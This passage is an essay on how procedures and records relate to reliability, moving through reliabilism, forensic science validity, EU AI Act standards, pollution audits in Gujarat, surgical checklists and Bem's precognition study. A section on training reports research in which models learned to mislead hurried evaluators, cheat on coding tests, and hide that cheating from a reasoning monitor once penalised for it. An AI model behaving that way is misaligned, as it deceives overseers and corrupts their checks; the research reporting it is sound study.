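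Laurence BonJour's clairvoyance example raises the opposite difficulty. Norman is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant, but he has no evidence that he has this power, or that such powers do or don't exist. One day he comes to believe, through clairvoyance, that the President is in New York City. The belief is true and comes from a reliable process, so simple reliabilism implies that it is justified. BonJour thought it plainly wasn't, because Norman himself has no reason to think it is true.

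Goldman had already dealt with an easier version. His character Jones has accurate memories of being seven, but his parents, whom he has excellent reason to trust, tell him falsely that those memories are not genuine. Jones still believes them. To explain why this is wrong, Goldman added the condition that no other reliable process was available to the person that would have led him to give up the belief. Jones fails this condition because he could have considered his parents' testimony, while Norman seems to meet it because he has no evidence to consider.

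Some reliabilists have therefore added further conditions. Jack Lyons holds that a belief that doesn't rest on inference is justified only if it comes from a system that developed through learning and inborn constraints, and he suspects that we imagine Norman's power as the result of some recent accident. Leplin (2007), in *In defense of reliabilism*, requires the person to apply the process intentionally, and separates the justification of a belief from the justification of the person who holds it. Others accept that Norman is justified. They can point to people who sort newborn chicks by sex with great accuracy but cannot say how they do it. Many philosophers are willing to say that these people know which chicks are male.

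Unlike Norman, though, the chick sorters have a track record. Suppose a model always gives the right closing date for government investigations but never cites a source, and a reader believes it the first time she uses it. Her process never fails if it is described as "believing this model about closing dates", but it often fails if it is described as "believing any model that writes fluently". She would have believed a much worse model just as readily, which is a reason to choose the second description, but a reliabilist needs a general rule for choosing.

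### Which process sets the rate

This is the generality problem. Goldman noticed it in 1979, and Richard Feldman and Earl Conee later made it a central objection to reliabilism. In their example, Smith looks out of his window on a sunny afternoon and believes that there is a maple tree near his house. We can describe the process he used as perception, as vision, or as seeing a maple tree on a sunny afternoon, and each of these may have a different rate of true results. If we describe the process so narrowly that it happens only once, its rate is 100% if the belief is true and 0% if it is false. If we describe it very broadly, Smith's clear view and a glimpse in the dark get the same rate.

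The problem is easy to reproduce with an AI agent. Suppose an agent has made 1,000 claims by searching the web and citing what it found, and someone has established which are true. A tool call is a single action, such as a search or a page visit. All the figures are invented.

| Description of the process | Claims | True | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and cite | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |
| Search and cite on medicine | 200 | 180 | 90% |
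| Search and cite with 150 tool calls | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Search and cite on medicine with 150 tool calls | 20 | 15 | 75% |

A new medical claim from a run with 150 tool calls belongs in all four rows. If justification required a rate of, say, 78%, the claim would be justified under the first two descriptions but not under the other two.

Goldman suggested that the relevant processes should work on inputs with any content. He wanted to exclude processes such as "believe whatever the Pope asserts", which would be reliable if the Pope were infallible but would not, he thought, justify anyone's beliefs. The rule would also exclude "search and cite on medicine". But a patient with a medical question would be foolish to ignore that the agent does better on medicine than on other subjects.

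James Beebe proposes measuring the rate of true results in the broadest class of cases that can't be divided into groups with different rates. Here the rate varies with both the subject and the number of tool calls, so we would need a class at least as narrow as the one in the last row. We might well have to divide it further, by disease or by the age of the source. Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson object that Beebe's method either fails to pick out one process or keeps narrowing the class until a process counts as reliable exactly when its result is true.

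Olsson would rather rely on how people ordinarily describe things. People tend to call a labrador a "dog" rather than an "animal" or a "labrador", and experiments by Martin Jönsson found similar agreement when people described how someone had reached a conclusion. Most people would probably say the agent "looked it up", but that describes both an agent that compares every figure with the source and one that only glances at the page.

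Goldman has more recently questioned whether we need a unique description. A spectator who watches Geraldine sink over 80% of her basketball shots can conclude that her technique is reliable without being able to describe it. This seems right as long as she keeps taking similar shots. Similarly, the agent's overall record is a good guide to its next 1,000 claims if they are a similar mixture, but a poor guide to a batch of only long runs.

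Melchior argues that checking avoids the problem because the checker's intention to use a particular method determines which method is being used. This reply doesn't work for knowledge, since people learn many things without intending to use any method, but it suits written procedures well. If a company sets out to check claims by searching and citing, that is its method, whether a run takes five tool calls or 150.

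But intentions can be vague. "Check the source" might mean opening it or comparing every number with it, and those two methods have very different false-pass rates. Some steps in a procedure also lack the right intention. If a model writes "verified" only because a template has a space for it, nobody has used a method to find out whether the claim is true, so Melchior's first condition fails and the question of sensitivity doesn't arise.

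Even when the intention is precise, the reader still has to choose which rate to use. The company's method is "search and cite", with a rate of 80%, but a patient reading a medical claim from a long run has reason to prefer the 75% in the last row. That figure is based on only 20 claims, though, and 15 true claims out of 20 would be unsurprising if the real rate were anywhere from a little over 50% to almost 90%. A narrower description fits her case better but leaves her with less evidence, so how far to narrow it depends on how many claims someone has tested.

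## The view that procedures are evidence of reliability

The patient in the last example could consult a record of 1,000 tested claims, but most people who read an AI model's answer have no such record. At best they know that the model had to open every source it cited, or that the company behind it follows a published standard. On a third view, facts like these are evidence that an answer is reliable, much as a clean kitchen is evidence that the food is safe, but they don't make it reliable.

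The strength of such evidence depends on how much more common the procedure is among reliable systems than among unreliable ones. Suppose a buyer is choosing among 100 AI research tools, and half of them are reliable enough for her purposes. If 45 of the 50 reliable tools follow a checking procedure, but only 15 of the 50 unreliable ones do, then 45 of the 60 tools that follow it are reliable. Learning that a tool follows the procedure should raise her confidence in it from 50% to 75%. If 45 of the unreliable tools followed it too, her confidence should stay at 50%. The main difficulty with the view is that nobody can do this calculation without first finding out which tools are reliable.

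### Durán's reliability indicators

The philosopher Juan Durán has developed a version of this view for computer programs, which he calls computational reliabilism. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) argues that we can trust a program's output without seeing how the program arrived at it, though many people think we can't. This matters for large neural networks, because nobody can follow all the calculations inside them. On his definition, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it, meaning one that produces true outputs most of the time. He adds that people must have specified, coded and maintained the algorithm using what he calls reliability indicators.

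Durán explains the idea with a microscope. We trust it because its makers relied on the laws of optics, because the person using it knows what to look for, and because other scientists are able to accept or reject what that person reports. For algorithms he describes three types of indicator:

- Technical performance includes accuracy, error rates, the handling of data and comparisons with cases whose outcome is known. Therac-25, a radiation machine whose faulty software gave patients overdoses, did badly here because its makers had not tested it thoroughly.
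- Computer-based scientific practice is about whether the program draws on sound theories and on people who know the subject.
- The social construction of reliability is what the relevant community makes of the program and its outputs, through debate, further testing and attempts to replicate the results.

BenevolentAI, a system for searching biomedical data and research papers, shows how the types work together. It used accepted knowledge about diseases, genes and drugs to propose baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers then warned that the drug might weaken the body's defences against other viruses, which would be dangerous for patients with poor immune systems. The team that used BenevolentAI accepted this limit. Durán counts the debate as an indicator because it helped settle when people should rely on the system.

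In an earlier manuscript, *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, Durán called his account frequentist, meaning that reliability was how often outputs are right. He now prefers to call reliability a propensity, a tendency to produce true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, whether or not those cases ever come up. Durán thinks little in his chapter depends on this choice. But it matters a good deal for a new system, which has no record, and for one whose record comes from unusually easy questions.

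### A face classifier that passed its tests

Durán's main example of misplaced trust is a neural network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016. It sorted more than 1,850 ID photos into "criminal" and "non-criminal". About 1,120 of the photos showed people with no convictions, and the rest showed people whom the police wanted or the courts had convicted. The network scored 0.954 on a standard measure of performance, which Durán takes to mean that it was right about 95% of the time. (Strictly, this measure is the probability that the network ranks a random photo from the criminal group above a random photo from the other group. The share of photos it sorts correctly can be lower.)

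Wu and Zhang then gave the photos random labels and retrained the network. If it could still tell the two groups apart, it would have been finding patterns in noise, and the original result would have meant little. Its accuracy fell to 48%, about the same as chance, so the original network had apparently picked up some real difference between the two sets of photos. Wu and Zhang also tried to allow for lighting, camera angle and clothing, and when they changed the network's design, its accuracy was similar to the original network's.

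Durán still denies that the network's classification justifies anyone in believing that a person is a criminal. He points out that Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the positions of the planets well but was wrong about how they move, and that researchers can produce high accuracy by choosing convenient data and settings. His main objection is that who counts as a criminal depends on laws, courts and social conditions, and the network used nothing that psychologists or criminologists know about these. It did well on some technical indicators but had no support from the other two types of indicator.

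This seems to conflict with Durán's own definition, on which an algorithm is reliable when most of its outputs are true. This one is right about 95% of the time, so its outputs seem to be justified however little theory went into it. Durán could say that the indicators are part of reliability. But then they would no longer be evidence of something else, and he would be much closer to the view that following the right norms justifies a belief.

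I think a better answer, based on his preference for propensities, is that the 95% describes one set of photos and not a tendency.

Durán doubts that the accuracy would hold on a larger and more varied set. The random-label test showed that the network had learned some difference between the groups, but not which one. For example, if the two sets of photos came from different kinds of source, the network might have learned to recognise the source. The labels are also a poor reference standard because they record whom the police and courts picked out, including by mistake. On this reading, the missing theory is a reason to expect the network to fail on new faces, and testing it on new faces could show whether it does.

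Even a network that kept its accuracy could mislead people. Suppose it correctly sorts 95% of the criminal group and 95% of the non-criminal group. In Wu and Zhang's photos, about 93% of the people it labeled criminal would belong to the criminal group, but in a crowd where only one person in 100 belonged to that group, only about 16% would.

### Whether a method works and whether someone followed it

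In 2016, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a group of scientists and engineers who advised the White House, published *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*, a report on methods for comparing a sample from a crime scene, such as a hair or a fingerprint, with one from a suspect. The report distinguishes foundational validity from validity as applied, a difference that a record of checking tends to obscure. A method has foundational validity if empirical studies have shown that it is repeatable, reproducible and accurate, with error rates that suit its intended use. Validity as applied requires that the examiner can use the method reliably, did so in the case at hand, and claims no more for the result than the studies support.

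DNA analysis of a sample from a single person has foundational validity, but a laboratory can still mix up two samples. With bitemark comparison, the method itself is the problem, even if an examiner follows the usual steps perfectly. In the few studies available, false-positive rates were typically above 10%, and examiners could not consistently agree on whether an injury was a human bite. PCAST concluded that standard protocols, accreditation and professional experience are no substitute for measured accuracy.

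How researchers measure a method's accuracy depends on how much judgment the method involves. An objective method has steps exact enough for a machine, or a person using little judgment, to carry out, and researchers can test each step separately. With a subjective method, researchers have to treat the examiner as a black box. They give many examiners samples whose origin only the researchers know, and count the mistakes.

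AI checks fall into the same two groups. A script that tests whether links open is an objective method, but a model that decides whether a page supports a claim is closer to a human examiner, even when its instructions are detailed. Someone therefore needs to measure the model's errors on claims with known answers.

### What the FBI's hair examiners told juries

FBI examiners used to compare hairs under a microscope and testify about whether a hair from a crime scene could have come from the defendant. In 2012 the Justice Department and the FBI began reviewing this testimony in more than 3,000 criminal cases, together with the Innocence Project and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers. The reviewers looked for statements that went beyond what the science could support. According to Wisconsin Watch (2017), these included claims that a hair came from one particular person and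 claims that put a statistical weight on a match.

By March 2015 the FBI had reviewed about 500 cases, including 268 in which an examiner's testimony had helped the prosecution at trial. NACDL's *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis Review Project* reports that juries heard erroneous statements in 257 of the 268, or 96%. At least 35 of the defendants received death sentences, and the reviewers found errors in 33 of those cases. Innocence Project's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors in at least 90%* (2015) reports that 26 of 28 analysts made erroneous statements in testimony or laboratory reports.

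The 96% is the share of trials with overstated testimony, which doesn't show how often the matches were wrong, because an examiner can overstate a correct match. A 2002 FBI study comes closer to measuring wrong matches. It used mitochondrial DNA to re-examine hairs from 170 earlier samples. Examiners had called the hairs indistinguishable in 80 cases, and in 9 of these (11%) the DNA showed that they came from different people. The true number may be higher, because maternal relatives share mitochondrial DNA.

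As PCAST acknowledges, even the 11% is not a false-pass rate, because the study doesn't report how often examiners correctly told different people's hairs apart. The 11% also depends on how many of the suspects had actually left the hair.

The Justice Department defended the method in 2016 by citing a 1974 study in which an examiner made 370,230 comparisons and failed to distinguish only nine pairs of hairs, an apparent error rate below 1 in 40,000. But the examiner knew that every comparison was between hairs from different people. When two examiners repeated the exercise in 1990, they made no false matches, but both recognised only two of the 15 pairs that came from the same person. A low rate of false matches can therefore result from rarely declaring a match at all.

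### A presumption in European law

The EU's AI Act gives legal weight to following a procedure. Under *Article 40* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a high-risk AI system or general-purpose model that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the Act's requirements, to the extent that the standard covers them. European standards organisations write these standards at the European Commission's request. This presumption of conformity applies only after the EU has published a reference to the standard in its Official Journal. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission first reviews whether the standard accurately reflects the law.

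The standards are late. The European standards bodies adopted one on quality management on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026), but adoption alone does not create the presumption. In the same month, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were delayed. The requirements had been due to apply from 2 August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU product law. The presumption remains, though it does not extend to companies that follow the Act's codes of practice.

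A presumption of conformity concerns legal compliance, and a company with excellent quality management can still sell a system that gives false answers. But the Act's requirements do address poor accuracy, and companies need some way of knowing in advance whether they comply. So the presumption may be good policy even if it is weak evidence about any particular answer. It is hard to say how weak, because evaluators can't measure how much a standard improves accuracy until they can measure accuracy well. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, list immature evaluation among the reasons why AI is difficult to standardise, along with its random behaviour and its dependence on data.

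### How an indicator earns its weight

Durán admits that he can't fully say how much each indicator should count, or what to do when indicators conflict. This matters for cases like hair comparison, which had trained examiners, an established laboratory and long acceptance in court, all of which closely resemble his second and third types of indicator. He could reply that the third type also includes testing and replication, where hair comparison did badly. That seems right, but then the testing should have outweighed everything else.

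His other indicators also rely on known outcomes. He gives weight to programming techniques that have a history of success in other programs. He also imagines a version of BenevolentAI that uses no medical theory, and says researchers could come to believe its drug proposal once it fitted what they knew about the disease and clinical trials had shown that the drug worked.

Indicators are still useful because they let people apply evidence from cases where the outcome is known to cases where it isn't. A DNA laboratory can know that its method works without knowing who committed a crime, because researchers have tested the individual steps and genetic databases show how rare a given profile is. Similarly, a new program built from well-tested parts deserves some trust before it has any record of its own. A track record alone can't justify that trust, which is the best argument for treating procedures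 as evidence.

The evidence applies to new cases only if they resemble the old ones in the ways that matter, and small differences can matter a lot. PCAST compared studies in which firearms examiners tried to identify the gun that had fired a bullet or cartridge case. In four of the studies, the right gun was always among the candidates, so an examiner could succeed by picking the closest match. The examiners made 2 false identifications in 10,207 definite answers, or about 1 in 5,100. In a study by the Ames Laboratory, a US government lab, the right gun was often absent, as it can be in real cases. When it was absent, examiners made 22 false identifications in 1,443 definite answers, or about 1 in 66, and gave no definite answer in a third of the comparisons.

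PCAST judged that firearms analysis lacked foundational validity because the Ames study was the only suitable one and nobody had reproduced it. But if procedures are evidence of reliability, a single good study should carry some weight, and a jury learns more from "wrong about once in 66 definite answers" than from "valid" or "not valid". However, five of the 218 examiners made 20 of the 22 errors, so the average overstated the error rate of most examiners and greatly understated that of those five.

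Durán accepts that a system may be reliable only locally. He cites Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, although he notes reports that many of the claims made for it were inflated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs agreed with the best judgment of local doctors. (The doctors may sometimes have been wrong, of course.)

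With language models it is harder to tell when the kind of question has changed. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, point out that a model may do very well on one task and fail on a similar one, and users may not notice when it has moved from the first to the second. Suppose a company tests a research agent only on questions that its archive can answer. The agent can do well by always reporting the closest thing it finds, as the firearms examiners could when the right gun was always present. Its users will also ask questions that the archive can't answer, and the test gives almost no evidence of how often the agent will then report something false.

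## The view that documented checks turn into ritual

Sceptics think that documented checks usually stop being informative once buyers start to look for them. In the earlier example of 100 AI research tools, 35 of the 50 unreliable ones had no checking procedure. If their makers learn that buyers prefer tools with one, they have a reason to add it, and they will probably choose the cheapest version that buyers accept. Once 30 of them have done so, the procedure is as common among bad tools as among good ones, and a buyer learns nothing from seeing it.

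The best-known sceptic is Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics. According to the school, auditing used to be a neutral way of gathering and presenting evidence about an organisation, and Power was the first to notice that it had become a way of governing. In *The Audit Society* (1999), first published in 1997 with the subtitle *Rituals of Verification*, Power traces the change to political demands for accountability and argues that people expect more from audits than auditors can deliver.

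An auditor visiting a school can more easily check whether it has a policy for reviewing lessons, and whether somebody signed the review forms, than whether the teaching is any good. So the auditor examines the school's system for controlling its own work, and the staff learn to produce what the auditor can examine. After a few years the school may have excellent files on its lesson reviews without anyone knowing whether its pupils learn more. Power thought audits could also harm the organisations they were meant to improve, because staff start to value whatever they can document.

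The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan had described something similar in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations adopt many formal rules because governments, funders and the public expect them, whether or not the rules help with the work. When a rule gets in the way, staff keep it on paper and do the job differently, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Close inspection would expose the difference, so managers tend to avoid it and trust that everyone is doing their job. This can happen without anyone lying, and the staff may be doing good work, but the paperwork is no longer evidence of it.

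Power (2019), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, offers an explanation of why auditing persists and spreads, but he also says that it can add value and does not think it must become ritual. The sceptics therefore need to explain when a record stops being evidence.

### Why the record comes apart from the result

Their explanation depends on what people are rewarding and what it costs to supply:

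1. A buyer or regulator wants a result that is hard to observe, such as true claims or clean air.
2. She asks for a record, because careful work usually leaves one and she can read it at once.
3. She attaches a reward to the record, such as a contract or a licence.
4. Producing the record alone costs less than producing the result.
5. Suppliers drop the work that doesn't show, and the ones who keep doing it lose business to cheaper rivals.

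The last step can happen even if every supplier starts out honest, because the careful ones may go out of business. The fourth step is the one that can fail. A student at the blackboard can't write out a correct solution to a new equation without solving it, so the teacher can safely reward what is on the board. But typing "I checked all 40 sources" takes a few seconds, while checking them might take a day.

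This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, he observed that statistical relationships tend to break down once policymakers use them to control the economy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its popular wording in a 1997 article on audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

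That wording is too strong if taken literally. A measure that people have reason to manipulate gets worse, but it may still carry some information. Finding out how much requires comparing the record with measurements of actual conditions, as researchers in India did for pollution.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a system with many safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years. They visited each plant in three seasons, took readings and filled in a standard report. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row and could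 lose its certificate for false reports.

However, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, though a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported. The regulator considered the reports too inaccurate to use and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Industry went to court to abolish the requirement, arguing that the regulator wasn't following up on the audits.

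To find out how inaccurate the reports were, Duflo and colleagues sent independent engineering colleges to take the same measurements at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. The clearest comparison is for suspended particles, a form of air pollution with a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. At plants under the existing rules, auditors reported 93% of readings as within the limit, and 73% as between three quarters of the limit and the limit. The colleges found 19% in that range and 59% over the limit.

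Readings just under the limit don't prove fraud on their own, but the colleges' readings didn't bunch there as the auditors' did. The colleges' readings would have bunched there too if plants had cleaned up just enough to comply, or if the regulator had set the limit where most plants already were. The colleges also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported, so some reports made plants look dirtier than they were. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a figure just inside the limit was cheaper than measuring and documenting a very clean chimney.

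Across all eight pollutants in the comparison, the colleges found about 56% of readings within the limit, while the auditors reported about 84%. If the colleges were right, the auditors passed at least 65% of the readings that should have failed. The figure is exactly 65% if the auditors never failed a reading that should have passed, and higher otherwise. So at most 66% of the readings that auditors passed were really within the limit, compared with 56% of all readings, and a regulator would have lost little by ignoring the audit.

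### A repair that worked for two years

The experiment was also a test of a remedy. It covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat, and the researchers randomly chose about half of them for new rules with four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- The auditor's fee came from a central fund. It was 45,000 rupees in the first year, whatever the report said, which was enough to cover the work.
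- The engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

False reports of compliance became about 80% less common. Under the new rules, the auditors' figures were much closer to the colleges'. Auditors reported 67% of readings as within the limit, when about 62% really were. On the same assumption as before, the false-pass rate fell from about 65% to about 14%, and around 92% of the readings that auditors passed were within the limit. Some bunching remained. For suspended particles, auditors still put 39% of readings just under the limit, compared with 14% for the colleges.

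Some audit firms, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year, worked under both sets of rules at the same time. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new rules, so it is hard to explain the improvement by saying that those rules attracted more honest auditors. The firms already knew how to measure pollution, and did so when they had a financial incentive to.

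Average pollution from the plants also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest plants released less into the water, but the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator rarely cut off a plant's electricity or threatened to close it when a reading was slightly over the limit, but did so more than 70% of the time when a reading was over ten times the limit. An accurate audit gave a plant a reason to clean up only if the regulator was likely to act on it.

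The researchers introduced the reforms as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed, but they argue that the parts depended on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with repeat measurements. If nobody checked the work, auditors could take a higher fee without doing better audits. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, although the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also warn that the results might weaken over time, for instance if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

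Gujarat is strong evidence for the sceptics' explanation. It is weaker evidence for Power's thesis, because he was mostly concerned with honest auditors who inspect management systems, while many of Gujarat's auditors apparently made up numbers. The reform also counts against the most pessimistic version of the view, because the auditors filled in the same kind of report under the old and new rules, and under the new rules it was a fairly good guide to the pollution.

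### Surgical checklists in eight hospitals and in Ontario

Surgical checklists are a harder case, because nobody pays surgical teams to report deaths as survivals. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (2009), Haynes, Weiser and colleagues tested a 19-item list, later promoted around the world, in eight hospitals from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. The list was meant to make care more consistent and improve communication within the surgical team. The researchers compared patients who had surgery before the hospitals introduced the list with patients who had surgery afterwards, and found that death rates fell by almost half.

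Hospitals in many countries then adopted checklists, and Ontario required them. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at each of 101 hospitals. Each period included more than 100,000 procedures, according to NEJM Journal Watch, which summarises medical research.

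| Study | Deaths before | Deaths after | Complications before | Complications after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues, eight hospitals | 1.5% | 0.8% | 11% | 7% |
| Urbach and colleagues, Ontario | 0.71% | 0.65% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

The Ontario figures adjust for differences between patients, and the small fall in deaths could easily be chance. The study was large enough to make a fall like the one in the eight hospitals very unlikely, but it can't rule out a smaller benefit, and a 10% reduction in deaths would matter a great deal across a province. However, Urbach and colleagues also found no improvement in readmissions or length of stay.

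In the subtitle of a follow-up article, *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, the same team asked whether checklists had been "overpromised or underdelivered". Sceptics would say underdelivered. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health, who wrote the editorial accompanying the Ontario study, doubted the hospitals' own figures, a view The Hospitalist summarised in the headline *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. Ticking a box is easier than making a busy team pause before the first incision, so if Ontario's hospitals had to show completed checklists, some teams may have filled them in without having the conversation they were supposed to start.

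There are also good reasons to think the first study overstated how much the checklist helps. It had no comparison group of hospitals without the checklist, so other improvements during the study could have contributed to the results. The eight hospitals also started with higher rates of death and complications, which left more room for improvement. Patient Safety Solutions' newsletter, *What's New in the Patient Safety World*, points out that outcomes improved even though teams did not follow every item. It describes a debate over whether the benefit came from the list itself or from a change in culture that accompanied it. If the change in culture produced most of the benefit, requiring the list alone would achieve little, however faithfully teams read it out.

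A third possibility is that three months was too short for teams to learn to use a checklist well. The way a hospital introduces the checklist may also matter as much as the list itself.

Observers in the operating rooms could have helped tell these explanations apart. If teams were only ticking boxes, observers would have seen them skip steps that the forms recorded as done. If teams were carrying out every step and patients did no better, the problem was the checklist, and more honest records wouldn't have helped. The Ontario study relied on administrative records, which can contain information on how patients fared but not on whether anyone paused before the incision. It therefore supports the sceptics less strongly than the Gujarat study, in which researchers checked the reported pollution against their own measurements.

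### Training that rewards looking correct

Training can put language models under pressure similar to that on a business owner worried about losing a licence. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers, and developers then adjust the model to produce more of what those people approve of. Approval stands in for correctness, as a compliant audit report stood in for clean air. If people approve of answers that look right as much as answers that are right, training will strengthen whichever kind is easier to produce, even if the model has no intention of deceiving anyone.

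Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens. They trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, and gave people a few minutes to judge whether each result was correct. After training, people approved more answers, but the models were no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers as correct rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and about 18 on the programs.

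The answers showed how this had happened. On the reading questions, the trained model got better at defending wrong answers, sometimes with invented evidence. Its programs became harder to read, and some of the wrong ones passed the simple tests that evaluators tended to write. In terms of Bayes' rule, training had raised f without making the claims true more often. The experiment used small models that are now far out of date, and its evaluators were in a hurry, so its figures are weak evidence about current systems. But most people who read an AI model's answer also spend only a few minutes on it.

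Automatic grading can cause a related problem even when it never marks a wrong answer as right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most popular tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Suppose a model has a 25% chance of correctly guessing an obscure person's birthplace. A guess earns 0.25 points on average, while answering "I don't know" earns nothing, so a developer who wants a high score should train the model to guess every time.

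As an example, OpenAI's post about the paper compares two of its models on a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost every question and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer one, GPT-5-thinking-mini, declined to answer 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. The older model ranks first by correct answers, but among the questions each model answered, the newer one was right about 46% of the time and the older one about 24%.

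Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 75% confident, and taking off three points for each wrong answer. A guess with a 25% chance of being right then earns an average of 0.25 − (0.75 × 3), or −2 points, so saying "I don't know" is better. For a confidence threshold T, the penalty is T / (1 − T). If the chance of being right is p, the average score for answering is p − (1 − p) × T / (1 − T), which is above zero exactly when p is greater than T.

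This resembles the accuracy bonus in Gujarat, because the reward depends on how closely the claim matches the truth, not on how confident it sounds. Both also require somebody to have the right answer. If the answer key is wrong, the penalty teaches the model to repeat the key's mistakes.

Developers can also turn the record of a model's reasoning into a target, so checking the reasoning as well as the answer may not avoid this problem. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, trained a model on programming tasks where it could cheat, for example by making the tests pass without writing the requested program. The model often wrote in its reasoning that it was going to cheat, so a second model could catch it by reading that reasoning. When the researchers penalised the model for such reasoning, it learned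 to keep cheating without mentioning it, which made its reasoning a worse guide to what it was doing.

The judge model in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* seemed to reward self-questioning, which may be a milder form of the same problem. The study's checking program is closer to what the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, but it works only for claims that a program can test. OpenAI has also tried rewarding a model separately for an honest confession of what it did.

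A company that copied the Gujarat reform by having an independent party recheck a random 20% of a model's claims would get a good estimate of the model's reliability, but the model's behaviour might not change. Duflo and colleagues found tentative signs that audit firms whose work the colleges had recently rechecked became more accurate even at plants under the old rules, presumably because the firms now expected to be caught there too. Finding errors in the claims of a model already in use usually doesn't change the model, unless someone adds the results to its instructions or its next round of training. If that training rewards the model for passing the recheck, the recheck has to test whether the claims are true, or the model will learn to pass it rather than to make true claims.

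## Accepted research methods that produced false findings

In 2011 the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, a leading journal in its field, published evidence that people can sense the future. *Feeling the Future* (Bem, 2011) reported nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, and eight of the nine gave statistically significant results. Daryl Bem was a well-known psychologist at Cornell University, he used standard statistics, and his paper had passed peer review, but few of his colleagues believed the conclusion. The paper is therefore a good test of the idea that following a field's norms makes a conclusion likely to be true.

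In the first experiment, 100 students looked at two curtains on a screen and guessed which one hid a picture. The computer chose the picture and its position only after each guess, so the students should have been right half the time. With erotic pictures they were right 53.1% of the time, about 48 more correct guesses than expected by chance in 1,560 trials. With all other pictures they were right 49.8% of the time. By convention, psychologists call a result significant if there would be less than a 5% chance of getting one at least as large when there is no real effect. For the erotic pictures, that probability was about 1%.

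Bem designed his experiments to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the size he expected. If the false-positive rate was 5%, each significant result multiplied the odds that the effect is real by 16. Someone who began by giving precognition one chance in a million should have finished Bem's paper believing it exists, at odds of about 900 to 1. Most readers instead concluded that something was wrong with the experiments, or that the false-positive rate was far above 5%.

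The replications supported the doubters. FORRT's *Feeling the future*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, lists eight replications, of which seven failed and one had mixed results. One paper reported three attempts to repeat a memory experiment, with 150 participants in all, and the combined result was slightly opposite to the predicted effect. According to *Why the Journal of Personality and Social Psychology Should Retract Article* (2018), a blog post since updated by its author, believers in extrasensory perception and sceptics later ran a joint study using strict methods and also found no effect. They concluded that biased methods probably explained the positive overall effect in earlier studies.

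Eliot Smith, editor of the journal that published Bem, confirmed in a letter on Discover's website that he had rejected a paper that tried to repeat Bem's work because it was a replication. He had also rejected a paper reporting successful replications of Bem for the same reason. Rejecting both was even-handed, but it is hard to reconcile with Longino's demand for recognised places for criticism. The journal did help to correct the record in 2012, when it published one of the failed replications that FORRT lists, by Galak and colleagues.

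### How permitted choices produce false positives

A researcher makes many small decisions during a study, such as when to stop recruiting participants, which measures to analyse and which participants to exclude. In 2011 most psychologists considered it normal to make some of these decisions after looking at the data. Each decision can be reasonable on its own, but together they give the researcher several chances to find a significant result, and the researcher may report only the analysis that found one.

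If there is no real effect, a single test has a 5% chance of a false positive. With seven independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%, and with 14 it is just over 50%. Analyses of the same data overlap, so it usually takes more of them to reach these rates.

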